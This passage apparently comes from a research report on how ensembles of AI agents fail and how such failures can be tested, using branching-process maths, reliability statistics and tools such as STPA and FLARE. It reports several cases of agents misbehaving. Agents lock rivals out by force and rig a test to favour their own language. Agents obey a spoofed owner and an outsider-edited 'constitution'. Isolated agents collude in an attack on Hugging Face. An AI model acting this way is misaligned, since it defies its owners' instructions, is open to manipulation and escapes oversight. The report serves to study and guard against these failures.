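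Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: truce, where all the agents agreed on a resolution; force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

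Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests. In some of its runs, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce also did not mean that the owners got what they wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and let the winner keep the server. The agent that favored Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but were likely to favor Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The server could end up in only one of the three languages, so at least two owners would be disappointed, and the agents had no authority to decide which. The better truces ended with the agents asking a person to step in.

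In Anthropic's experiment, the three agents ran on the same model and could inspect the same server, so they had a fair chance of working out what the others were doing. Agents from different firms might see only that their changes kept disappearing. But firms rarely give outsiders' agents such extensive rights on their servers, which would limit the damage.

### A conversation that lasted nine days

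Some loops simply keep going. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with the OpenClaw framework and gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to make them fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord, and most used email. The agents could run commands and edit their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

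One of the researchers, who owned none of the agents, told two of them to act as relays, each answering the other's messages with its thoughts and another question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The agents designed a coordination protocol, a goal nobody had given them, and one set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

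In the branching model for errors, this exchange has R = 1 because each message leads to exactly one more, so it neither dies out nor grows. It also used few tokens, under 7,000 a day. If a third agent had been given the same instruction, each message in the shared channel would have drawn two replies. The number of replies would then have doubled every round, and a single message would have led to about a million replies in the 20th round alone.

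The researchers had tried to start such loops in other ways. They asked one agent to watch some files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. When they asked an agent to keep updating a file and check whether it was out of date, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another attempt, an agent read its own messages in a shared channel and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code to compare with the other copy's, but realized its mistake after about six minutes.

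The study describes sixteen cases, five of which it lists as failed attempts, and many of the sixteen involve false messages or pressure from a person. One agent accepted a stranger as its owner because he had copied the owner's display name. The same agent adopted a "constitution" that an outsider could edit, followed the harmful rules the outsider added, and shared the document with another agent without being asked. A different agent refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. No deception was needed in another case, where an email server stopped working after one researcher sent ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

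Agreement between the agents was sometimes weaker evidence than it seemed. Two agents correctly dismissed an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and each took the other's agreement as support. If the warning had been true, both would have believed the impostor. In a more encouraging case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like attempted manipulation, and the two agreed to be more careful.

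Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, and say they did not aim to estimate how often agents fail. One example can show that a weakness exists, but a few examples from people trying to cause trouble are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers also did not record every failed attempt. The agents were less independent than the design suggests, because people started most of their actions and software bugs often stopped scheduled tasks from running. Nothing in the two agents ended the nine-day exchange, but it began with a person's instruction, so it does not show that agents would start one on their own.

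The researchers got the idea for the test from an earlier incident. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### What would have stopped these failures?

Designers have long used three simple remedies for loops and overload. A rate limit restricts how often an agent may act. A damping rule makes it respond less strongly, and a stop condition makes it halt when some limit is reached. They would have had very different effects on the failures above:

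| Failure | Rate limit | Damping rule | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices | Slower growth only | Effective only if bordeebook gave up nearly all its markup | A maximum price would have ended the growth |
| Flash crash | A fixed number of sales per minute would have cut the link to volume | A smaller share of volume would have weakened the loop | A minimum price would have halted the fund's program |
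| Job queue | Effective if the queue enforced it | Longer waits after each refusal would have worked if all agents used them | Fewer requests, but some jobs never done |
| Contradictory tasks | A slower conflict | Little help | Effective if agents stopped once others undid their work |
| Nine-day exchange | A cheaper exchange, still without end | Effective if agents sometimes did not reply | A message limit or deadline would have ended it |

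Making bordeebook adjust its price gradually, the obvious way to damp the book prices, would have slowed their growth but not stopped it. If bordeebook had moved only a tenth of the way to its target each day, the gain would have fallen from 1.268 to 1.027, and the price would have doubled every 26 days instead of every three. To stop the growth, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup to 0.17%, leaving it almost no profit if it had to buy the book from profnath. Gradual adjustment does help in the warehouse, where the agents overshoot. If each of the five agents ordered a tenth of the shortage instead of half, the imbalance would halve each round, though an agent working alone would then take much longer to fill the shelves.

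A maximum price would have been simpler, and either bookseller could have set one alone. If bordeebook had refused to go above $500, profnath would have stopped at $499.15. But a program with such a limit would underprice a book that was worth more.

A rate limit would have slowed the mutual fund's sale. If the fund had spread its 75,000 contracts evenly over the 405 minutes of a full session, it would have sold about 185 a minute. Its program averaged about 2,700 a minute between 2:32 and 2:45. A slower sale would have left the fund exposed for longer to falling prices, the risk it wanted to reduce.

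The job queue is harder, because one agent's restraint does not protect the system. Suppose an agent waits one second after its first refusal and doubles the wait each time. After ten refusals, it will have waited about 17 minutes in total. In that time, an agent that asks 30 times a second makes more than 30,000 requests. The agent that waits will probably lose its place to the other, so its owner has little reason to keep the doubling rule. The queue's operator can impose a limit on every agent, but a per-agent limit does not cap the total if new agents keep arriving.

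The relay agents could have ended their exchange without counting messages. If each had replied to any given message with a probability of 90%, an exchange would have lasted ten messages on average. Some useful conversations would also have ended early, including one in ten after the first message.

Stop conditions can also halt an agent that is working properly, just as the owner did who mistakenly shut one down. Other people can exploit them too. If an agent stops whenever its work is undone twice, anyone with access to the work can stop it. The safeguard in Chicago had a narrower trigger, a price move beyond a set range, and still let traders submit or cancel orders during the pause. It covered only one market, and an ad hoc ensemble usually has no exchange that could order all its members to pause. A pause also leaves the agents' rules unchanged, so somebody has to change one before the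 agents restart. Profnath cut its price by more than 99.99%, to $106.23, but the price was rising again within four days.

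## Why are the time and form of a failure hard to predict?

A price limit or a message limit helps only if somebody sets it before the failure, so owners would like to predict whether, when and how their ensemble will fail. They can be nearly certain that it will fail and still know very little about when it will fail or what form the failure will take.

Suppose an ensemble handles purchases, and count each purchase as one episode. If every episode fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n episodes is

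1 − (1 − p)^n.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for systems such as flight controls. If p, the chance of failure in each episode, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a failure within 50,000 episodes is 99.3%. The first failure comes after 10,000 episodes on average, but there is a 5% chance that it comes within the first 513 and a 5% chance that it takes about 30,000 or more. For an agent that makes 20 purchases a day, those limits are 26 days and about four years. The form of the failure can't be predicted from p either. It could be a duplicate payment or a truckload of unwanted cleaning fluid.

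This case is favorable because p stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that if p changes over time, a tester has to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even more testing. In an ad hoc ensemble, p can change for reasons that no owner sees.

### Coincidences, message order and silent updates

A dormant fault may cause an error only after a rare combination of events. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test would almost certainly miss such a fault, but it would cause about two errors a year across 10,000 copies of the software running continuously.

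Debugging leaves mostly faults that rarely cause failures, because testers tend to find those that cause failures often first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose more than elevenfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

The mistake over bottles and cases needed an order without a unit, a product sold only in cases, and a buyer with no earlier price to compare. Suppose these three conditions hold independently for one order in 50, one in 20 and one in 10. On average, all three coincide once in 10,000 orders, or once every 500 days at 20 orders a day. If the supplier starts to sell everything by the case, the mistake happens every 25 days, although nobody has changed an agent or given it more work.

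Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually fails because of a specific combination of events, so a program that survives a difficult test may still fail on an input that looks easier. A bridge is easier to test, because engineers can often assume that a structure which survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one. The combinations that cause failure are even harder to list for language models. Reid and colleagues note that these models are sensitive to small changes in wording and can lose track of a task in a long context, and that researchers still find such weaknesses difficult to characterise.

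The order of messages can also determine whether a fault causes an error. Suppose a supplier has 60 cases left each day, and two buyers' agents each want 50. Each agent asks how many are available, then orders. The supplier's agent accepts any order up to the number it last gave that buyer. If one buyer orders before the other asks, the second learns that only ten remain and goes elsewhere. If both ask before either orders, the supplier sells 100 cases but has only 60.

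Suppose each buyer's agent takes two seconds between asking and ordering, and starts at a random moment in an eight-hour day. The two purchases overlap about once in 7,200 working days, or 29 years. If both buyers switch to a slower model that takes a minute instead, the purchases overlap about once in 240 working days, or once a year. The new model may make better decisions, and the supplier, whose agent has the fault, has changed nothing. If both agents start as soon as the supplier publishes its morning price list, the oversale happens every day.

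A tester could easily try every possible order of the steps in two short purchases. But four agents that take five steps each can interleave their steps in about 11.7 billion ways. Most of these orders probably lead to the same result, so the tester has to work out which ones don't.

An unannounced model update can change many of these probabilities at once. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault in software may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the software may become. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The same reasoning applies to a model update, but the other owners do not know that the model has changed, so they keep relying on the old model's record.

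Anderson suggests that something in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's code repository, could also make many agents misbehave at once, but does not estimate how likely this is. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, about one agent fails each day, and the owners soon learn what the failures look like. If a single trigger causes all of them, the owners see no failures for 999 days on average, and then 1,000 on the same day.

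### Why do cascades near the threshold vary so much?

Even after an error occurs, it is hard to predict how many agents it will affect. When R, the average number of further mistakes each mistake causes, is close to the threshold of 1, the average cascade size is a poor predictor of the next cascade's size.

Suppose every message has two readers, and each accepts an error and passes it on with probability a, so that R = 2a. For this case, di Santo, Villegas and colleagues (2016), in *A simple unified view of branching process statistics*, give the probability that a cascade affects exactly S agents, including the first:

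(2S)! / (S! · (S + 1)!) · a^(S − 1) · (1 − a)^(S + 1).

The factorials count the paths the error could take to reach S agents. Those agents have 2S readers between them. For the cascade to stop at S, S − 1 of the readers must accept the error and the other S + 1 must reject it, which gives the two powers.

When R is exactly 1, the formula for large S is close to

0.56 · S^(−3/2).

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than a bell curve. A cascade of more than 1,000 agents is about a third as likely as one of more than 100. The table shows how the chance of a large cascade depends on R, assuming an unlimited supply of agents.

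| R | Average size | More than 10 agents | More than 100 | More than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 11.7% | 0.03% | Effectively 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21.3% | 1.2% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1.0 | No limit | 33.6% | 11.2% | 3.6% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 47.3% | 33.9% | 33.1% |

When each mistake causes one further mistake on average (R = 1), about half of all cascades affect four agents or fewer, but one in 28 affects more than 1,000. At R = 1.1, most cascades either stop early or never stop, and very few end at a size between 100 and 1,000. The pattern does not depend on having exactly two readers. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) derives the same power-law exponent for other distributions of the number of further mistakes.

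An owner who measured R would still face a wide range of outcomes. Suppose the owner follows 500 errors, counts the mistakes they directly cause, and estimates R at 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.96. The average cascade could then involve anywhere from about 6 to about 25 agents.

The duration of a cascade is just as hard to predict. At R = 1, the chance that a cascade lasts longer than a given number of rounds falls only in inverse proportion to that number. A cascade's size grows roughly with the square of its duration, so one that lasts twice as long affects about four times as many agents. Di Santo and colleagues also found that if new errors keep appearing while earlier ones are still spreading, cascades can merge, which makes large cascades more common than the simple formula implies.

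These results matter little for the purchase, which has only four agents. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) finds that the power law holds only for cascades much smaller than a limit set by the size of the system. The power law is more relevant to large open populations, but only if their R is near 1, and R is still unknown for ordinary mistakes.

*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) discusses a conjecture that power grids move towards the threshold by themselves, but says that how they would do so is unclear. Firms that use agents might also move towards it, because a check that rarely catches anything looks like a needless expense, and each check they remove would raise R a little. This is speculation, and firms might equally add checks after every bad cascade.

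### How much does a clean record establish?

Suppose an ensemble has completed n episodes without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p, an owner needs a record so long that an ensemble with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p episodes without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 episodes, or about four years at 20 purchases a day. If one failure occurs along the way, the total required rises to about 47,000 episodes.

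The record counts only while the ensemble stays the same. If its membership changes after 500 episodes, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

A run of 500 episodes without a failure is still consistent with a rate as high as one failure in 167 episodes, or about one every eight days. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 episodes are too few to establish that. The next ensemble will start without any such record.

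Littlewood and Strigini, and Butler and Finelli, originally made this argument about software whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli consider a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. An ad hoc ensemble of purchasing agents has a much less strict reliability target, but the ensemble may change within weeks.

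Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a forecast. For an observer who begins with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So after 500 clean episodes, there is an even chance that the next 500 will all be clean, but less than a 5% chance that the next 10,000 will be. An observer may have good reason to start out more optimistic, but for a run much longer than the test, nearly all the confidence has to come from that starting belief.

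Pooling records from many groups of agents may not support the stronger claim, because some faults affect every episode of one group and none of another, as when two agents use different units. If an owner pools 500 clean episodes from each of 60 groups, the owner has 30,000 episodes but only 60 observations that bear on these faults. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of similar groups could still fail every time.

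Past successes are also a guide to the next group of agents only if that group resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem for a firm that trusts a new product because its earlier products succeeded. If an observer starts with no information and sees n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success at the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 95% after 20. Even this estimate assumes that the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

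Faster testing removes part of the difficulty. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system may be testable to a very high standard if it rarely receives inputs but can process each one quickly. A purchasing ensemble might be such a system. If a simulated purchase takes a minute, one machine can run 30,000 in 21 days, and 1,000 machines can run them in half an hour. However, the test has to include the other firms' agents or accurate stand-ins for them.

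In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and agree that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubts then become whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much a tester can show depends on the system and the available evidence. A simple protection device in a nuclear plant allows much stronger claims than a large, distributed air traffic control system, which an ad hoc ensemble more closely resembles.

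### Normal accidents and their critics

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a theory of why the form of some accidents is hard to foresee, based on two properties of dangerous systems. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with little slack, so a failure spreads before anybody can intervene. In a system with both properties, several small failures can combine unexpectedly and then spread. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, however hard people tried to prevent them.

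His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misread the reactor's state and reduced its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Neither the valve nor the light would have been very dangerous alone.

Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Safety devices may reduce one danger but make the system more complex. In an ensemble of agents, for example, an extra reviewing agent can itself misread a message.

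The purchase has both properties to some degree. Free-text messages let the agents affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and automatic payment leaves no time to notice a mistake. The coupling is easier to change. If the bank's agent held every unusually large payment for a day, someone at the buyer's firm might see the bill for $57,600 before the money left. The misunderstanding about units would be just as likely, but it would cost less. The firm would have to accept slower purchases.

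Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin disputed Perrow's pessimism. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents despite their complexity and tight coupling. They attributed this to practices such as constant training, backup staff who check one another's work, open reporting of mistakes, and letting whoever knows most about the problem decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

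Andrew Hopkins went further in 2001 and argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He thought management failures explained it well, especially failures to pass on information. Scott Sagan sided largely with Perrow after comparing the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favor the optimists, but he found many close calls.

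The dispute is hard to settle because neither theory offers a precise measure. An observer can call a system complex after it fails, or call an organisation highly reliable until it has an accident. But the optimists' examples give only limited reason to expect ad hoc ensembles to be reliable. An aircraft carrier stays reliable while replacing much of its crew every year, but the newcomers have had the same navy training and join one chain of command. Agents from four firms have nothing similar, and a firm that learns from a near miss may be unable or unwilling to tell the others.

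Analysts on both sides of the dispute could usually list the parts of the system they were studying, but people may not foresee which AI agents will interact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages in July 2026. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so a forecast that treated the agents as separate would have left out the group that carried out the attack.

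### What can be predicted?

Researchers had foreseen the general kind of failure in the July incident. Anderson notes that Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might combine or collude and acquire dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member had. They did not predict when this would happen or which agents would form a group. Such a warning can still be useful, because an owner who knows that isolated agents may find one another can check whether they are communicating.

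Designers can also predict which of two arrangements is more likely to fail. Other things being equal, an error should spread further if it starts with a manager whose instructions the workers trust, if more agents read each message, or if the checkers all run on one model. These comparisons can guide a design even when nobody knows the absolute failure rate.

Numerical forecasts need records of past cascades. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses branching models to describe how outages multiply in a blackout without modelling the whole grid. When different kinds of component affect one another, the largest eigenvalue of a table of their average effects replaces R. A table for n kinds has n² entries, each the average of a separate distribution. With 50 types of agent, a forecaster would have to estimate 2,500 distributions,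 and some pairs of agents may never have met.

A change in the size of small cascades could be a warning. In the two-reader model, when R rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of cascades that affect more than ten agents rises from about 12% to about 21%. An operator who can see all the agents might notice this before a very large cascade occurs. But in the purchase, each firm sees only its own part, so a cascade through all four could look like four unrelated mistakes.

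Studies have tested a few warning signs within single runs, such as the incorrect checks that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. If half of all runs fail, more than 80% of the runs with an incorrect check will fail. But if only 1% of runs fail and those two rates stay the same, more than 95% of the runs with an incorrect check will succeed. A sign that works well on difficult test tasks may therefore be of little use in an ensemble that rarely fails, unless false alarms do almost no harm.

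Some failures may give no useful warning. In models of two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it, losing a few more parts can cause a fairly healthy system to collapse completely. A dormant fault can cause an equally abrupt failure in a much smaller system. For example, the supplier's agent may have got every quantity right until the order for bottles arrived.

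## How can an ensemble be tested before its members are known?

An owner who does not know which agents its agent will meet can still study the roles they will play, run trials with stand-ins, and deliberately damage messages. None of these methods is as good as testing the real group. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues argue that organisations should test the whole system rather than its components. The tester should assemble all the agents as they will be deployed, put them in a sandbox (an isolated copy of their working environment), and let them interact over many rounds, because failures of interaction often take time to develop.

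An organisation that governs every agent can follow this advice. The members of a marketplace could too, if its rules required joint tests and somebody supplied a shared sandbox. In an open environment, an agent's owner has to simulate the others. Reid and colleagues accept this as a fallback, but warn that the results depend strongly on what the tester assumes about the simulated agents.

### Analysing interactions on paper

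Hazard analysis needs no running agents, so it can begin before anybody knows who the partners are. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw who controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask in which of four ways it could be unsafe, and look for causes. For payment in the running example, the analysis might begin like this:

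| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The goods arrive but the supplier gets no money | The delivery notice never reaches the bank's agent |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The buyer pays for 28,800 bottles | The stored amount came from the supplier's own confirmation |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The buyer pays before the supplier has reserved any stock | The buyer's agent mistakes a quotation for a confirmation |
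| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A standing order keeps paying after the contract ends | The cancellation reached the supplier's agent but not the bank's |

The analysis concerns roles, so it can still apply if the supplier changes. The number of cases also grows slowly. If four agents control three actions each, the analysts have 12 × 4 = 48 cases to consider, compared with the 230,300 possible groups of four agents drawn from 50 types. The analysis produces a list of constraints, such as a rule that the bank's agent must not pay an amount that only the supplier has stated.

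STPA gives no probability of failure, and it covers only the losses and actions that the analysts thought of. Someone who did not know that oxygen mattered could ask all four questions about the surgical laser and still miss the risk of fire. A stranger's agent may also be capable of actions that are not in the drawing.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents Agentology, a notation for such drawings. Its structure diagrams mark each agent as deterministic, probabilistic or human, and use different lines for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the shared environment. Its process diagrams show events in order, with dashed arrows for feedback that reinforces or inhibits an earlier step.

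An analyst can search the diagrams for loops that contain only reinforcing feedback, since these are likely to be unstable. For example, training on other models' outputs forms such a loop unless people first correct the false statements in them.

A diagram of the two Amazon booksellers would have shown their loop, but it would have looked the same if profnath had undercut its rival by enough to make the prices fall. A diagram can therefore show an analyst where to measure a loop's gain, but not how large the gain is. Darius and colleagues also assume that similar structures produce similar effects, which their constructed scenarios cannot confirm.

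### Trials with held-out partners

A held-out partner is an agent that the developer keeps out of development and uses only for the test. The replacement test that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 works on a similar principle. Melting Pot, which DeepMind published in 2021, applied this principle to learning agents in simple game worlds. The evaluators trained a background population in advance, and the agents under test met it only at the end. These agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others, so they sometimes had to fit in with conventions that the background population had already formed.

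Concordia takes a similar approach with language models. The agents act in ordinary text, and another language model narrates the results. A 2024 NeurIPS contest put entrants' agents into situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably across new partners and settings, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Those agents ran on models that are now at least two years old. Newer models did better in Anthropic's experiment with the lying scout, but the scouts were simple scripts.

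A firm needs to know how much worse its own agent does with strangers, which a contest's ranking doesn't show. Suppose the buyer's agent completes 96% of purchases correctly with familiar partners and 81% with held-out ones. The 15-point gap could arise because the agent adapts badly or because the held-out partners are harder to deal with. To separate these effects, the tester can run a reference agent that has not met either group. If the reference agent's score falls from 90% to 80%, about ten of the 15 points probably come from the partners.

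As with pooled records, the number of partners can matter more than the number of purchases. An agent that works with all 20 partners drawn at random from a population could still, at 95% confidence, be incompatible with up to 14% of that population. This limit applies only to the population the tester assembled, which may not include the supplier that the agent meets next month.

### Simulated populations

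Reid and colleagues' 2025 report on risk analysis treats simulation as the main tool for testing a group of agents before deployment. A simulation needs the agents, an environment that responds to them, the channels and databases they share, and the controls that will apply to them. The environment is artificial, but the agents should have the same models, instructions and tools as in real use. Adding one tool or rewording an instruction can effectively create a different agent. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest rewording instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

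The tester also has to vary the size of the group. In the warehouse example, the swings between shortage and surplus never die out with four agents and grow with five, but a simulation with three agents would give a reassuring result however long it ran.

Short runs can mislead in the same way. Under the booksellers' rules, the price of a $35 book rises to about $71 after three rounds, which might not worry anyone, but reaches about $44,000 after 30.

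A simulation can also remove a suspected cause, which is difficult on a live network. Darius and colleagues describe an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who built a small social network whose users were all language-model agents. It had no recommendation software, which people often blame for echo chambers, but echo chambers still formed. Echo chambers therefore did not require recommendation software in this network, though human users might have behaved differently.

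Because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, the tester has to repeat each simulation. Running eight agents for 200 turns each, 300 times over, takes 480,000 turns for a single configuration. Even then, a rare failure may not appear. To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend disturbing the system on purpose instead of running it many more times under normal conditions.

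### Injected faults

In fault injection, the tester causes a fault and records how the system responds. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, corrupting an intermediate result, delaying a reply or returning contradictory data. The tester then checks whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. Their earlier report also suggests placing a malfunctioning agent in the group.

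In the purchase, a tester could change the supplier's confirmation from 50 cases to 1,200 and count how often the buyer's agent accepts it. This estimates *a*, the chance in the branching model that a reader accepts an error and passes it on. The buyer's firm can run the test alone, because it inserts the error where messages enter its own system and does not need to know which supplier might send such a message.

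The estimate applies only to faults like the injected ones. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, credible falsehoods did far more damage than plain ones, so a firm that injects only obvious nonsense is likely to underestimate the damage from a plausible mistake about units.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make some of these tests exactly repeatable by replacing the language model with a mock, software that returns replies the tester has written in advance. The system records every step in a trace, and an automatic check fails if the trace differs from what the tester expected.

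The buyer's firm could replace the model with a mock that always requests a $57,600 payment and check that the payment software rejects the request. A pass would mean that the software stops this request whichever supplier misled the model. The firm would also need trials with the real model to measure how often it makes such a request.

The same method can test human supervisors. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping actions known to be bad into the queue that people must approve, and counting how many they catch under a normal workload. The workload matters because a reviewer who spots the order for 1,200 cases in a quiet test may miss it when it is the 200th request of the day.

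### How FLARE looks for failures

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to find the ones that make it fail. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted fuzzing to teams of language-model agents. One of the systems tested, ShortsMaker, uses a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director to make short videos. Its settings did not allow any agent to speak twice in a row, so the director could not end the job after making the video, and the team went into a loop.

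FLARE starts from the team's source code. A language model reads the agents' instructions, settings and tools, along with the rules of the framework they run on. It then writes a specification of how the agents depend on one another, what each must do, how each may use its tools and when the work should end. For example, the specification for ShortsMaker requires the director to make the video after the sound and pictures are ready, then end the job.

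Next, a language model lists the behaviours that a thorough test should produce, which gives two measures of coverage. Coverage within agents is the share of listed behaviours that occur in the tests. The list includes each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: saying nothing useful for three turns, carrying on after the work is done, and drifting from the assigned task. Coverage between agents is the share of permitted speaking orders that occur. ShortsMaker has one permitted order if the sequence is fixed and two if the agents can choose, since the voice actor and graphic designer can work in either order.

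FLARE then generates tests from a set of starting tasks written by another model. It varies the conditions by changing one agent's underlying model, the randomness of that agent's output, or the initial order of the agents if that order isn't fixed. It does not reword the starting tasks, because the specification might no longer fit them. If a test increases either kind of coverage, FLARE becomes more likely to choose the same starting point and kind of change again.

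To judge a run, FLARE condenses the records into the speaking order, the tool calls and excerpts from the agents' messages. One language model compares these with the specification and reports violations. A second model reviews the report, and the two discuss it until they agree or reach a round limit. Since the excerpts come from the beginning, middle and end of messages, the models could miss a wrong figure elsewhere.

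Hui and colleagues used FLARE to test 16 open-source applications built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework, each 80 to 550 lines long. FLARE covered 96.9% of the permitted speaking orders, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing tools. Coverage within agents was almost the same, at about 91% and 90%. FLARE reported 56 failures specific to agent teams and five crashes. LLM-Fuzzer found six crashes, Frelatage four and PythonFuzz two, but none found failures specific to agent teams.

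The other tools could not recognise a failure that did not crash the program. The difference between 56 and zero therefore shows the value of checking agents' behaviour against a specification, but it is not a fair comparison of how well the tools search. Of the 56 failures, 41 concerned an individual agent's task or its use of a tool. In one of these, an agent told to analyse property in Rome used data for Milan. Only 15 concerned the order in which agents acted or the way the work ended.

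The count also depends on which model does the judging. With Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, FLARE reported 67 team-specific failures, although its coverage of speaking orders fell to 90.6%. Human reviewers found 61 of the 64 parts of the original specifications correct, but the paper describes no similar check of the reported failures, so some of the 56 may be false alarms.

A test run can also reach high coverage and still contain a serious misunderstanding. In the purchase, the mistaken order for 1,200 cases passes from buyer to supplier, carrier and bank in the permitted sequence. If no other sequence is permitted, this one run gives 100% coverage between agents. The judging models could detect the error only if the specification defined what the quantity meant.

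FLARE is most useful to a firm that has the source code of every agent in the group. Each firm in the purchase could run it on its own agents, but none could run it on all four. The buyer's firm could write a stand-in for the supplier and test its own agent with it. FLARE would then take its specification partly from the stand-in, so the specification would include any wrong assumptions the firm had made about real suppliers.

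### When is a simulation valid evidence?

Reid and colleagues call a test valid if it measures what the tester intends and supports the conclusion that the tester wants to draw. They borrow five kinds of validity from research on measurement. A simulation of the purchase would raise these questions:

| Kind of validity | Question about the simulated purchase |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the runs include sellers that count in cases, late replies and missing stock? |
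| Criterion | Do agents that score better in the simulation make fewer wrong purchases in real use? |
| Construct | Does the score measure correct deliveries, or only how often the agents said they agreed? |
| External | Will the agents behave in the same way with real suppliers' agents? |
| Consequential | What harm follows if the firm relies on the result and it is wrong? |

External validity is probably the hardest kind of validity to establish for an ad hoc ensemble. Testers simplify the world by giving agents fewer tools, tidier data and less time together. Adding detail helps only up to a point. A very detailed simulation may resemble marketplaces in general, but the tester may still be unable to match it to the specific marketplace where the agent will work.

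Reid and colleagues suggest that testers allow for this with a safety factor. If 2% of simulated purchases fail and the factor is five, the firm should plan for 10%. They recommend larger factors for complex settings but offer no formula for choosing one. If the simulation produced no failures, multiplying the observed rate still gives zero, so it would be better to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 500 episodes without a failure, that bound is about 0.6%, and a factor of five gives 3%. No factor can make up for a failure that the simulation could not produce, such as the mistake over cases when every simulated seller counts in bottles.

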